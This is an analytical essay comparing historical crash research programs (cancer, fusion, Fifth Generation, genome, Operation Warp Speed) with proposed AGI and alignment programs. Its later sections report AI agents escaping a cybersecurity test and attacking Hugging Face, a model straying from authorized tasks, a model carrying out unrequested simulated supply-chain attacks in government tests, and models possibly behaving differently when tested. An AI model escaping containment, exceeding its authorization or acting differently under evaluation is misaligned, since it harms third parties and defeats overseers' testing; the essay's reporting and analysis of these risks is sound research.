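| Cancer virus program (1964) | Vaccine against human leukemia | Five to seven years | Whether such a virus existed | No total promised; $49 million in 1972 | No vaccine, but useful supplies for other scientists | Never |
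| US magnetic fusion (1976) | Demonstration power plant | 1998, later about 2000 | How hot plasma loses heat | $15.5 billion planned; under half the planned yearly sums from 1982 | Best *Q* of 0.27 | 26 years so far |
| ITER (2006) | *Q* of 10 | First plasma in 2016 | How a burning plasma behaves; how to make many of the parts | About €5 billion planned; recent estimate €22 billion | Under construction | 18 years for first operation, on current plans |
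| National Ignition Facility | Ignition | September 2012 | Whether computer codes would hold at a new scale | $1.6 billion planned for the campaign; over $2 billion spent | Ignition in December 2022 | 10 years |
| Fifth Generation (1982) | Computers that reason, translate and converse | 1992 | What intelligence consists of | About ¥54 billion spent | Fast parallel machines | Never |
| Human Brain Project (2013) | Simulated human brain | 2023 | The brain's wiring and synapse strengths | €1 billion promised; €607 million received | Brain atlas and shared software | Never |
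| Superalignment (2023) | Solve the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence | July 2027 | How to supervise a system smarter than its supervisors | 20% of OpenAI's computing power promised; reportedly 1–2% received | One influential experiment | OpenAI closed it after 10 months |

### Late or never

Lateness is weak evidence of how open a program's science was. Large building projects with no scientific unknowns also run late, and ITER lost its first nine years mostly to poor management. The difference between late programs and those marked "never" is more informative. NIF achieved ignition ten years after its deadline, and ITER's managers can list the work they have left. Both started from a reaction that physicists had already produced. The programs marked "never" mostly lacked an agreed account of their subject, such as what caused cancer or what intelligence consists of.

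Two cases fit this pattern badly. Biologists understood single neurons fairly well in 2013, and the Human Brain Project mainly lacked measurements. Multiplying the number of synapses by the time it takes to measure one would have shown that ten years was too short. Magnetic fusion is in between, because physicists knew the reaction but not how heat escaped from the plasma. It also got less than half its intended funding, so its record cannot show whether the lack of knowledge or the lack of money mattered more.

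Some programs also succeeded without knowing the principles at the start. During the Second World War, the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), the American agency that ran civilian research for the military, looked for malaria drugs. It spread the work over many investigators because the problem was easy to divide, according to *Calls for new Manhattan Projects overlook crucial aspects of the World War* (Gross and Sampat, 2023). The investigators tested about 14,000 compounds, and one result was chloroquine, which doctors used for decades. Nobody had to know how the drug worked. Doctors treating childhood leukemia in the 1960s made progress in much the same way.

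In both cases a trial cost little and produced a result within weeks. A doctor could count the parasites in a patient's blood, or see whether the leukemia had gone into remission. Fusion researchers may wait ten years for a new machine, and the planners of the Fifth Generation project needed most of a decade to learn that fast inference did not enable computers to hold a conversation. Trial and error can make up for missing theory only if researchers have the money and time for many failed attempts.

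### Sarewitz and Nelson's three rules

According to Arizona State University, Sarewitz and Nelson's 2008 rules are meant to help officials judge a problem before spending money on it. Officials using the rules check whether the technology covers most of the chain of cause and effect, whether people can agree on how to judge the results, and whether research has a technical core to build on.

NIF and ITER do well on all three. Energy out divided by energy in is a clear measure, and both machines are larger versions of ones that had worked, though less well. The Human Brain Project fails the rule about criteria because nobody could say what a finished simulation would have to do. Superalignment partly fails it too, since its leaders counted convincing other researchers as part of solving the problem. The Fifth Generation's planners had a good way to measure their machines' speed but no way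 to measure their intelligence.

The National Cancer Act shows that a clear measure of progress is not enough. The death rate was a reasonable test, though Bailar and his critics argued about which death rate to use. But for most solid tumors, doctors had no technical core to improve.

The virus program is hard to judge by Sarewitz and Nelson's rules. Vaccination is their own example of a good technological fix, and the program's planners wanted a vaccine. But their plan broke the rule about cause and effect, because nobody had shown that infection helped cause childhood leukemia. An official who asked only whether vaccines work would have approved it. The rules have to be applied to the particular disease, and that takes some of the knowledge the program is supposed to produce.

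Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz, economists at the University of Zaragoza, later formalized the rules, which they see as a way to screen technologies within a longer process of choosing among them. That is probably the right way to use them. The rule about criteria is the easiest to apply early, since officials can ask what would count as success before anyone has done an experiment.

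### How much time money can buy

A simple model shows why a larger budget may not bring a goal much closer. Suppose that some of the work has to happen in sequence, because each step needs the result of the one before, and that people can split up the rest. Then

time to the goal = *S* + *P*/*s*

where *S* is the years of sequential work, *P* is the years the divisible work would take at the ordinary level of effort, and *s* is the multiple of that effort.

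If *S* = 8 and *P* = 12, the goal is 20 years away at the ordinary level of effort. Doubling the effort cuts this to 14 years, tenfold effort to 8 + 1.2 = 9.2 years, and a hundredfold effort to 8.1. The first doubling saves six years, while going from ten times the effort to a hundred saves about one. Computer engineers use the same arithmetic, called Amdahl's law, to calculate how much a program gains from extra processors.

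The 1976 fusion plan from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) has enough numbers to try this out. Dividing each path's total cost by its length in budget years gives its average annual cost.

| Path | Demonstration plant | Budget years from 1978 | Average spending per year (1978 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic II | 2005 | 28 | $580 million |
| Logic III | 1998 | 21 | $739 million |
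| Logic IV | 1993 | 16 | $923 million |
| Logic V | 1990 | 13 | $1,548 million |

Between Logic II and Logic IV, yearly spending rises by 59 percent and the time falls by 43 percent. Even if all the work were divisible, the model would allow a cut of only 37 percent. The planners were therefore assuming that the physics would not delay them. The overheads of a slow program account for part of the cut beyond 37 percent.

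From Logic IV to Logic V, by contrast, spending rises by 68 percent but the time falls by only 19 percent. Fitting the model to these two paths gives an *S* of about 8.6 years and a *P* of about 7.4 years at Logic IV's level of effort. On those figures, no amount of money would have produced a plant before about 1986. The estimate is rough because it rests on two approximate dates, but it suggests that the planners did see a limit.

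They also explained how to get around it. A program could have an earlier date for the same money, they wrote, if it took more risk by requiring "fewer demonstrated results" before each new step. Managers can shorten *S* this way by starting the next machine before the last one has produced results. If reviewers in 1979 had put off choosing an ignition machine until 1983, the planned date for the demonstration plant would have moved from 1998 to 2004. But in the early 1980s physicists learned that extra heating made confinement worse, which is the kind of result a manager in a hurry would not have waited for.

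The model is hard to use on an open problem because *S* in its formula has no value until somebody knows what the steps are. No planner in 1960 could have listed the steps that led to the leukemia drug imatinib, let alone said how long they would take.

Money may still help with discovery, because laboratories can sometimes search in parallel. If one laboratory has a 5 percent chance each year of finding a particular gene, it will take 20 years on average. Ten laboratories with independent chances have a 40 percent chance between them each year and will take about two and a half years. But their chances are independent only if they try different things, and scientists tend to crowd into the same promising area. Some waits can't be shortened, such as the five years a trial needs to measure five-year survival.

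### Tools, people and side discoveries

The eight programs' most useful results were often ones their leaders had not promised. Baltimore discovered reverse transcriptase using virus that the cancer program had grown. ICOT trained engineers who went back to their companies, and the Human Brain Project left a brain atlas. Thompson of Memorial Sloan Kettering credits the National Cancer Act with funding the tools of cell and molecular biology that later made immunotherapy possible. According to the center, about a third of people with cancer now receive immunotherapy, which directs the patient's immune system against the tumor. The center also says that immunotherapy and other new treatments can cure more than half of melanomas that have spread.

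NIF counts against the pattern, because its biggest result was the ignition it had promised. The Human Brain Project is a weaker example of the pattern than it seems, because most of its main products existed in some form before it began.

A better reason for doubt is that ordinary research also produces side discoveries. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) measured how often in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*. The NIH scores grant applications and funds them in order until the money runs out, so applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, but only the former get funded. In a given year, some research areas have more than their share of applications just above the cutoff, and so receive extra money for reasons that have little to do with merit. Azoulay and colleagues compared these areas with unlucky ones and followed the citations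 from grants to papers to the patents of drug and biotechnology companies.

A study of NIH funding found that an extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more private patents there, or about one for every two to three grants. Half of the patents that came from NIH money were for a different disease from the one the grant targeted. Patents are an imperfect measure, since most are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. Still, the study is good evidence that the money caused the patents, and it covers the NIH's ordinary funding system rather than a moonshot with a deadline.

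So a crash program doesn't deserve much credit just because its discoveries turned up in unexpected places. A fair test would be whether it produced more of them per dollar than grants would have, and nobody has made that comparison for any of the eight cases.

Whether officials call research basic or applied also seems to matter little. In *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017), Li, Azoulay and Sampat found no significant difference between basic and applied NIH grants in how often they helped to generate patents. This counts against both Mary Lasker's impatience with basic science and the view of the scientists who thought applied work was a waste.

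The wartime research effort is the best case for a program that met its goals and also left lasting gains. OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts worth over $9 billion in today's money, and it contributed to radar, mass-produced penicillin and early work on the atomic bomb. *Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2022) reports that the places that received most of this work, including what became Silicon Valley, went on producing more inventions for decades. *The Therapeutic Consequences of the War* (Gross and Sampat, 2025) found that the medical program, which took less than 5 percent of the budget, had "mixed results during the war", but that the fields it supported grew quickly afterward, especially in new subjects. Some of that growth would probably have happened anyway, since OSRD's managers chose fields that looked promising.

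OSRD, however, was not trying to solve open problems. James Conant, who helped run it, said that research in a crisis has to draw on "the basic knowledge at hand". The agency closed after the war, and its head, Vannevar Bush, used his report to the president to argue for government funding of basic research, guided by scientists.

### What it costs to change a scientist's mind

A crash program usually has to persuade scientists to leave what they are doing. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated how much money they want in return for changing direction. He looked at which scientists applied to NIH competitions that set aside about $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumors in children. He based his estimate on how far each scientist's earlier work was from the topic and how much money was on offer.

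According to *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019), a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million to change the direction of his or her work by 30 percent, a shift that is common in the data. That is much more than the NIH awards through any of its usual grants. Familiarity with the topic affected whether scientists applied far more than the size of the award did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), having earlier work in the closest 1 percent to the topic raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did.

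Myers also compared winners with losers whose proposals were equally good. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to what the NIH had asked for, but both effects faded after four or five years.

Shifting the research of a thousand established scientists by 30 percent would cost $4 billion, at $4 million each. If Myers is right, a program that grows quickly will spend much of its money on people who keep doing roughly what they did before. This may have happened under the National Cancer Act, which by DeVita's account at one point paid for half of the country's molecular biology. Paying for that work probably helped cancer patients more than forcing the biologists into drug trials would have.

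There are two reasons not to take the estimate too far. First, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), the published version of the study, found that more productive scientists pursue targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra cost. Second, a crash program doesn't have to rely on established scientists applying for small grants. ICOT borrowed young engineers, and the wartime agencies could appeal to patriotism. The Human Brain Project, by contrast, tried to redirect established neuroscientists, and 18 of its lead scientists resigned.

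### One approach or several

The Fifth Generation project committed to logic programming, the Human Brain Project to simulating the brain cell by cell, and the virus program to a single theory of cancer. Each found it hard to change course when the evidence went against its approach. ITER's designers chose its magnets before better ones existed.

Funding several approaches at once is expensive, though. Logic III in the 1976 fusion plan set aside $2 billion of its $5.5 billion construction budget for alternatives to the tokamak. Logic V, the fastest path, would have spent 46 percent of its construction money on them. The planners meant to test about six other ideas on a moderate scale, build large experiments for the best of these, and finish reviewing them by 1985. When Congress provided less money, the alternatives lost funding first.

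NIF shows that committing early to one machine can work. Livermore built one laser, but its designers could change the capsule, the gold cylinder and the shape of the laser pulse at fairly low cost, and after 2012 they changed all three. The Fifth Generation's engineers had built their machines to do logical inference and little else, so they couldn't use them to test a different theory of intelligence.

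OSRD's practice is a reasonable guide. Gross and Sampat say that it paid for parallel efforts on its most uncertain and valuable problems, and concentrated the work when it was building a complex system such as radar. A project as large as ITER has to concentrate, because a burning plasma needs a big machine and nobody can afford two. Funding work on alternative theories costs much less than building a second tokamak, so the programs that bet on a single theory are harder to excuse.

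### Programs that changed their goals

After 2012, NIF's managers emphasized its weapons work. The Human Brain Project's leaders changed its goal from simulating a brain to building a set of shared tools. In 1996, Congress told the American fusion program to do science without a target date for a power plant. In 1975, NCI relied on five-year survival rates while the cancer death rate was rising.

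Other programs didn't change their goals. ICOT finished close to schedule, and the Japanese government then let it end. ITER has moved its dates several times but still aims for a *Q* of 10. The Superalignment team had no chance to change its goal.

Most of the programs that lasted had a second reason to exist. NIF served the weapons program, ITER has a treaty and factories in every member's territory, and NCI has the support of voters who fear cancer.

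When a program changes its goal, as the Human Brain Project did, a review could easily give two grades, one for the original promise and one for the revised aims.

### Were the cases picked for failing?

The eight programs are well known partly because they disappointed people, so a list of them will naturally make crash programs look disappointing. They also aren't independent, since three are about fusion and two belonged to the same cancer institute. And whoever sorts them into "principles known" and "principles unknown" already knows how they ended, which could bias the sorting.

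Two successes make a useful check, provided that the question is what people knew on the day each began.

The Human Genome Project started in October 1990, with a plan to read the roughly three billion chemical letters of human DNA in 15 years for about $3 billion. Scientists had known the structure of DNA since 1953 and how it codes for proteins since the 1960s. Frederick Sanger had published a reliable way to read it in 1977, and companies were selling machines that partly automated his method. The longest DNA sequence anyone had finished by 1990 was a virus's, at about 230,000 letters, and the human genome was about 13,000 times as long.

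The unknown in the genome project was the cost. Reading one letter cost a few dollars, and at $3 each the whole genome would have cost three times the budget. The planners were gambling on cheaper methods that did not yet exist, but they already understood the principles. The work also divided almost perfectly. Twenty centers in six countries could read different pieces at once, so *S* was small and *P* was very large.

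The project's leaders declared it complete in April 2003, two years early and slightly under budget. Competition helped, because in 1998 the biologist Craig Venter started a company, Celera, to sequence the genome faster, and the public project sped up in response. That makes it hard to judge how soon the genome would have been sequenced without the public project, although Celera used the project's data. Even here, the leaders defined success to exclude about 8 percent of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches that their methods could not read. Other scientists did not finish the genome until 2022.

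Sequencing the genome was also supposed to transform medicine, and President Bill Clinton said in June 2000 that it would revolutionize the treatment of most diseases. Progress has been real, particularly for cancer and rare inherited disorders, but much slower than the speeches implied. The genome program met its engineering target early but is still far from achieving its medical purpose, because knowing the sequence does not explain how most diseases work.

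President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, the American program for Covid-19 vaccines, on 15 May 2020. He wanted the first doses by January 2021 and 300 million in all. NBER's *Long-Term Effects of the US Medical Research Effort During World War II*, a summary from a network of American economists, mentions it alongside the War on Cancer as a program that aimed medical research money at a set target, but the two programs had little else in common.

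By May 2020 scientists had known the new virus's genetic sequence for four months. From work on MERS, a related coronavirus, they knew which surface protein to target and how to hold it in the right shape. The first human trial of Moderna's vaccine had begun on 16 March, two months before the program existed. Scientists did not yet know whether the new methods would work in practice. Nobody had licensed a vaccine against a human coronavirus, or one made with messenger RNA, which gives the body's cells instructions for making the protein.

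The government responded by paying for several candidates at once, and by late 2020 it was backing six, made with three different technologies. It also paid for factories to make doses while the trials were still running, so that they would be ready if a vaccine worked, though they would be wasted if it didn't. This shortened *S* by risking money rather than evidence, the opposite of what the fusion planners had in mind. The companies still ran full trials with tens of thousands of volunteers, and the trials finished quickly because the virus was spreading so fast.

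Regulators authorized two vaccines in December 2020. The doses came late, and Americans had received 300 million only by June 2021. Pfizer developed the first authorized vaccine without government money, though it had a large advance order. Gross and Sampat call Operation Warp Speed largely successful but point out that no similar program existed for tests, treatments or school safety. Those problems lacked a ready list of candidates to fund or a single customer to buy the result.

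HIV is the best comparison. In 1997 President Clinton set a goal of developing an HIV vaccine within ten years, and the NIH created a research center to do so. Scientists had known about the virus for 14 years, and the test of success was as clear as it was for Covid-19, but there is still no vaccine. HIV mutates very quickly, and almost nobody's immune system clears it, so researchers had no natural example of success to copy. Covid-19 vaccine makers knew from the start that the body could beat the virus, because most people recover from it.

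The center's scientists also learned how to hold viral surface proteins in the shape that immune cells need to recognize, and later helped apply this to MERS. Moderna and Pfizer used that design in their Covid-19 vaccines.

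## AGI and alignment set against the earlier goals

As of December 2026, the United States had no public crash program to build AGI or solve alignment. People had proposed both, usually as a "Manhattan Project". The closest was the Genesis Mission, a federal program that uses AI to speed up other sciences.

### The call to race to AGI

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2000 to report each year on what trade with China means for national security. The first recommendation in its *2024 Executive Summary* is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commissioners also wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the Defense Department's highest priority, which moves those orders ahead of other customers'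 orders.

The commissioners' reason was competition with China. One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. But the recommendation sets no date or budget, and the commissioners did not explain why a government program would reach AGI sooner than the companies already trying.

Congress has not created the program. The technology chapters of USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) cover how China gathers data and its attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. In October 2026 President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported. The task force will coordinate policy and will not build anything. According to Cybernews'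 *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, Clayton has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal role. He gave much the same reason as the commissioners: "The risk of not being first is high."

Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in measures from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence. A ban would forbid much of what the commissioners had asked Congress to fund. Lau, Frame and colleagues think it is still unclear what lawmakers will do (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

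### The Genesis Mission

Trump signed the Genesis order on 24 November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". *Trump Administration Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Boost Science through AI* (McKenzie, 2025) reports that officials also compared it to Apollo. The order does not mention AGI. It directs the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines government supercomputers, federal scientific data and AI models trained for particular sciences. AI agents on the platform would test hypotheses and automate laboratory work.

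Most of the order's deadlines are short and achievable. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) sets the larger goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American research and development within a decade, which would require productivity to grow by about 7 percent a year.

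That goal has a 2035 deadline but no agreed test, because nobody knows how to measure the productivity of science as a whole. Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs the mission, puts American research spending at $1 trillion a year. In MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, he and the heads of two national laboratories decline to name a single outcome that would count as success. Spreading the money over many projects makes sense when nobody knows which will work, but it will make the doubling very hard to confirm or refute.

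In its first year the department received more than 5,000 proposals and started 297 projects. The 12 largest recent awards share $159 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects*. One went to Commonwealth Fusion Systems, the company building SPARC, for a computer model that mirrors a fusion demonstration machine. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion to the mission, and companies have promised $2.5 billion, mostly in computing and access to AI models. Together these commitments are less than 1 percent of one year's research spending.

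These totals come from FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*, where Gil also says that a lack of money is limiting the mission's impact. Congress said almost the same about fusion in 1980. Both chambers have rejected the White House's request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft would provide about $468 million for Genesis work. Gil also denies taking money from other research to pay for the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The mission depends on yearly appropriations, as fusion did, and its director is already asking Congress to treat it as a ten-year commitment.

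### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

The best-known proposal for a safety program is *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety*, published in May 2023 by the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank. It argued that AGI was coming too fast for ordinary regulation, and cited the forecasting site Metaculus, whose users then expected a weak form of AGI in 2026. By July 2026 they had moved their estimate back about two years, to August 2028.

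The foundation wanted the government to do five things:

1. Make the leading AI companies disclose their plans in confidence and agree on safety rules.
2. Build secure government data centers with no connection to outside networks.
3. Compel the companies to work together on alignment and to train risky models only in those centers.
4. Let outside scientists study the insides of large models.
5. Train models for the government's own use.

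The foundation's main economic argument is that companies train only the models they expect to be profitable, while a government could fund training runs with no commercial value and learn what very powerful models do years before companies could afford to build them. The foundation compares an upper estimate of $200 million for training GPT-4 with $24 billion, in 2023 dollars, for the atomic bomb. It admits that such training runs might produce a dangerous superintelligence, but would rather have that happen under controlled conditions.

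This safety program would begin by building more powerful models than anyone else has, so it is hard to distinguish from an AGI program with better containment. That containment matters a great deal. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. A data center with no outside connection would be much harder to escape, but the episode is a reason to doubt that developers notice quickly when containment fails.

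Van Merwijk (2022), in *Manhattan project for aligned AI*, imagined a project with tens or hundreds of billions of dollars and dozens of the best AI scientists, but doubted that it would work if it started then. He thought even very large sums would not be enough because the scientists did not share an understanding of the problem, and they also had no roadmap. He did not think conceptual work could be split up well, and he was skeptical that 40 top scientists could solve the problem in a few years. He wanted researchers to clarify the problem and narrow down the approaches before scaling up.

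His first obstacle has shrunk since 2022, because the heads of the largest AI companies now talk publicly about the danger. The second has shrunk less. No government has taken up either proposal, and the largest alignment grant so far, $160 million to Resolution, came from a philanthropy.

### Five tests for two goals

| Test | AGI | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Do people agree on the goal? | Roughly, but definitions set different bars | On the words, but not on what would prove success |
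| Do they trust a measure of progress? | Several, though models soon outgrow them | Only for failures they already know about |
| Do they know the principles? | They have a recipe that works and little theory of why | Not for systems smarter than their supervisors |
| How long does one trial take? | Hours for a small experiment, months for a full training run | Hours on a small model; the decisive trial needs a system nobody has built |
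| Can they split the work? | Much of it | Work on known failures, yes; new concepts, probably not |

USCC's definition of AGI sets two goals, first systems "as good as or better than" people in all cognitive domains, and then systems that would beat the sharpest minds at every task. A system could meet the first goal years before the second. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts, uses a third standard: AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

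Progress toward any of these is easy to see. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimates how long tasks would take a skilled person and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this length at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, from August 2025, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to 20 percent. By May 2026 it had reached at least 16 hours with Claude Mythos Preview, and METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. Recent estimates show the length doubling about every four months, and at that rate it would grow from 16 hours to a 40-hour working week in about five months.

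Scores on fixed tests have risen even faster. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from about 5 percent in July 2025 to 97.6 percent on a corrected set in September 2026, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI. On ARC-AGI-3, a test made of interactive puzzles that people can solve completely, the best score was about 0.5 percent in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent with the test's standard software and 99.9 percent with software that used features OpenAI had designed. ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

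Researchers still disagree about whether present methods are enough to reach AGI. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 survey put AGI at 2050, assuming it arrives this century, though the institute says recent results suggest that this expert is underestimating progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60 percent chance that an AI system will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. The benchmarks are strong evidence that present methods work on tasks people can score, but they don't show how much human work can be scored.

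Alignment is harder to measure. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably kept to its authorized tasks in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The tests caught this failure before the model's release. A pass would have been much less informative, because it would have shown only that the model behaved well in the situations its testers had thought of.

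A result for one model may also be a poor guide to the next. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of GPT-6 Astra in a simulated network with OpenAI's cyber safeguards turned off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its assignment by tampering with software that others relied on. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the figure for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol as 6.3 percent. Sol may have been better behaved, or it may have been less able to finish the attack. A low score can't distinguish the two, which matters most when the next model is more skilled.

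A very capable model might also notice that it is being tested and behave differently. Livermore's physicists had a similar problem when they relied on their codes to predict results on a much larger laser than before, but a fuel capsule behaves the same whether or not it is being tested.

### The argument from the earlier cases

Someone who thinks a crash program for alignment would fail can draw on the earlier cases like this:

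1. The programs that reached their goals, even late, began with known principles or with trials that were cheap, quick and easy to judge.
2. Programs that had neither left behind tools, trained people and side discoveries, but missed the goal they had named.
3. Nobody knows the principles for aligning a system more capable than its supervisors, and nobody can yet run a trustworthy trial on one.
4. So a crash program to solve alignment by a set date will probably miss it, though it may produce useful things.

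The same premises are more favorable to speeding up AGI. The recipe for building AI has little theory behind it, but researchers can try many variations and compare scores, much as wartime chemists screened thousands of compounds for malaria. AGI also has a natural example in the human brain, just as Covid-19 vaccine makers had the example of patients who recovered. For alignment, nobody can point to an example of people reliably directing something much smarter than themselves.

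The first two premises rest on about a dozen cases, several of them famous disappointments, so they support no conclusion stronger than "probably." They are also weak evidence about a program without a target date. The third premise is the one that new research could overturn.

### Trials that take hours

The best reason to think that alignment will go differently from fusion is that AI experiments are much faster. Fusion researchers waited decades for a new machine, while an AI researcher can train a small model in a morning. Anthropic's agents needed only about 30 minutes of training to test each idea for correcting a known failure. If fusion researchers had been able to try a new tokamak every half hour, they could have discovered in a day that extra heating makes confinement worse.

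But this speed applies only to experiments people know how to run. Japan's Fifth Generation engineers could also run a program in seconds, and it still took them years to learn that their approach would not work. Small models may not fail in the way large ones do, and a full-size model takes months to train. Some failures may show up only after a model has worked for days or gained access to something worth stealing, and people might not get a second trial after the most dangerous failures.

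Quick trials therefore only partly weaken the third premise. They make a large program worthwhile for every failure that researchers can reproduce in a small model, but they do little for failures nobody has seen.

### Money that is already there

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. That is about 30 times the foundation's figure for the whole Manhattan Project. Much of the money buys data centers that serve customers, and only a fraction goes to research, but no earlier crash program had spending on this scale.

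For AGI, this mostly undermines the case for a government program. A program the size of the Manhattan Project would add about 3 percent to what four companies were already planning to spend in a year. It might still help in other ways, such as pooling the companies' discoveries or getting power plants approved faster. The DX rating would mainly decide who gets scarce chips first.

Alignment looks quite different, because Resolution's $160 million equals about two hours of the four companies' spending. The comparison is a little unfair, since AI companies also fund their own alignment research and publish no totals. But a public program could plausibly multiply the effort outside the companies several times over, as the National Cancer Act did for cancer research. The field might not be able to absorb the money, though. Van Merwijk worried that there were too few people with a shared idea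 of the problem, and Kyle Myers' estimates suggest that established scientists are expensive to move to new topics.

### How much of the research AI does

Researchers in the earlier programs could not build more researchers. If AI systems can now do research, the records of cancer and fusion may be a poor guide to both AGI and alignment.

AI companies report rapid progress in automating their own work. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says its Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code it merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September the company said Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February, with people still supervising. The same month, in *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined tasks that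 would take a skilled researcher a few days. It wants a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Anthropic and OpenAI were both measuring themselves. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. At OpenAI, staff still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people had to step in on more than half of the successful agent tasks that took four to eight hours.

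The outside evidence is less favorable. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result. The agents fell short on the part of research that no test measures, though two papers are a small sample and authors may be hard to please about their own subject.

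Economists have found a similar gap in ordinary software. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang estimate that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). One possible explanation is that writing code takes slightly more than a third of the time needed for a release. Making that part 2.8 times as fast would then make the whole job only 1.3 times as fast.

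The two kinds of evidence are fairly consistent. AI systems do a large and growing share of the tasks that someone has specified and can check, but much less of the work of choosing questions and judging answers. The companies' numbers are rising quickly, so findings about models from the summer of 2026 may soon be out of date.

### When AI shortens the sequence

In the model *S* + *P*/*s*, *S* is the years of work that must happen in order, *P* is the work people can divide, and *s* is the level of effort. If AI only supplies more workers, it raises *s* but does not reduce *S*, so the earlier example with *S* = 8 and *P* = 12 still takes at least eight years.

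AI can do better than that if it also speeds up the steps in the sequence. Suppose a share *f* of the sequential time goes on reading, thinking and coding, and AI does those *k* times as fast. Then

time to the goal = *S* × (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*) + *P*/*s*

The table uses the same example, with AI ten times as fast and ten times the effort on the divisible work.

| Share of the sequence that AI speeds up | Years to the goal |
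|---|---|
| None | 9.2 |
| A quarter | 7.4 |
| Half | 5.6 |
| Nine-tenths | 2.7 |

The speedup therefore depends almost entirely on *f*. If Claude instantly did the 26 percent of work that it leads, and nothing else changed, Anthropic's research would go only about 1.35 times as fast, on the rough assumption that a share of the work takes the same share of the time. The gain becomes dramatic only when AI takes over nearly all the steps, which is why the companies care so much about automating the last steps that people still do.

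AI doesn't shorten the remaining 1 − *f*. Chip speed limits how quickly a large training run can finish. People need time to read an argument and decide whether they believe it, and AI may lengthen this step by giving them many more arguments to read. If the decisive trial for alignment requires a superhuman system, researchers have to wait until somebody builds one.

Nobody can yet put a value on *S* for alignment, so nobody can predict when it will be solved, even assuming a tenfold speedup. AI might help find the missing steps by searching in parallel, but copies of the same model are likely to have the same ideas, as Anthropic's agents mostly did when they worked on sycophancy.

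### Which goal a crash program would speed

Managers with a deadline tend to favor work they can measure. The National Ignition Campaign met nearly all its milestones but did not achieve ignition, and DARPA's Strategic Computing drifted from machine intelligence toward faster computers. A program chartered to pursue both AGI and alignment would have a benchmark score to show Congress for AGI, but mostly an absence of known failures to show for alignment. AI researchers add to this bias, since they also do best where a test can score the result.

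As a made-up example, suppose AGI is six years away at the present pace and alignment eight, so that people would have to manage AGI for two years without a solution. If AI makes work on AGI three times as fast and work on alignment one and a half times as fast, AGI arrives in two years and alignment in a little over five, and the gap grows to more than three years. If both go three times as fast, the gap shrinks to eight months. The danger therefore comes from speeding up work on AGI much more than work on alignment, rather than from faster research in itself.

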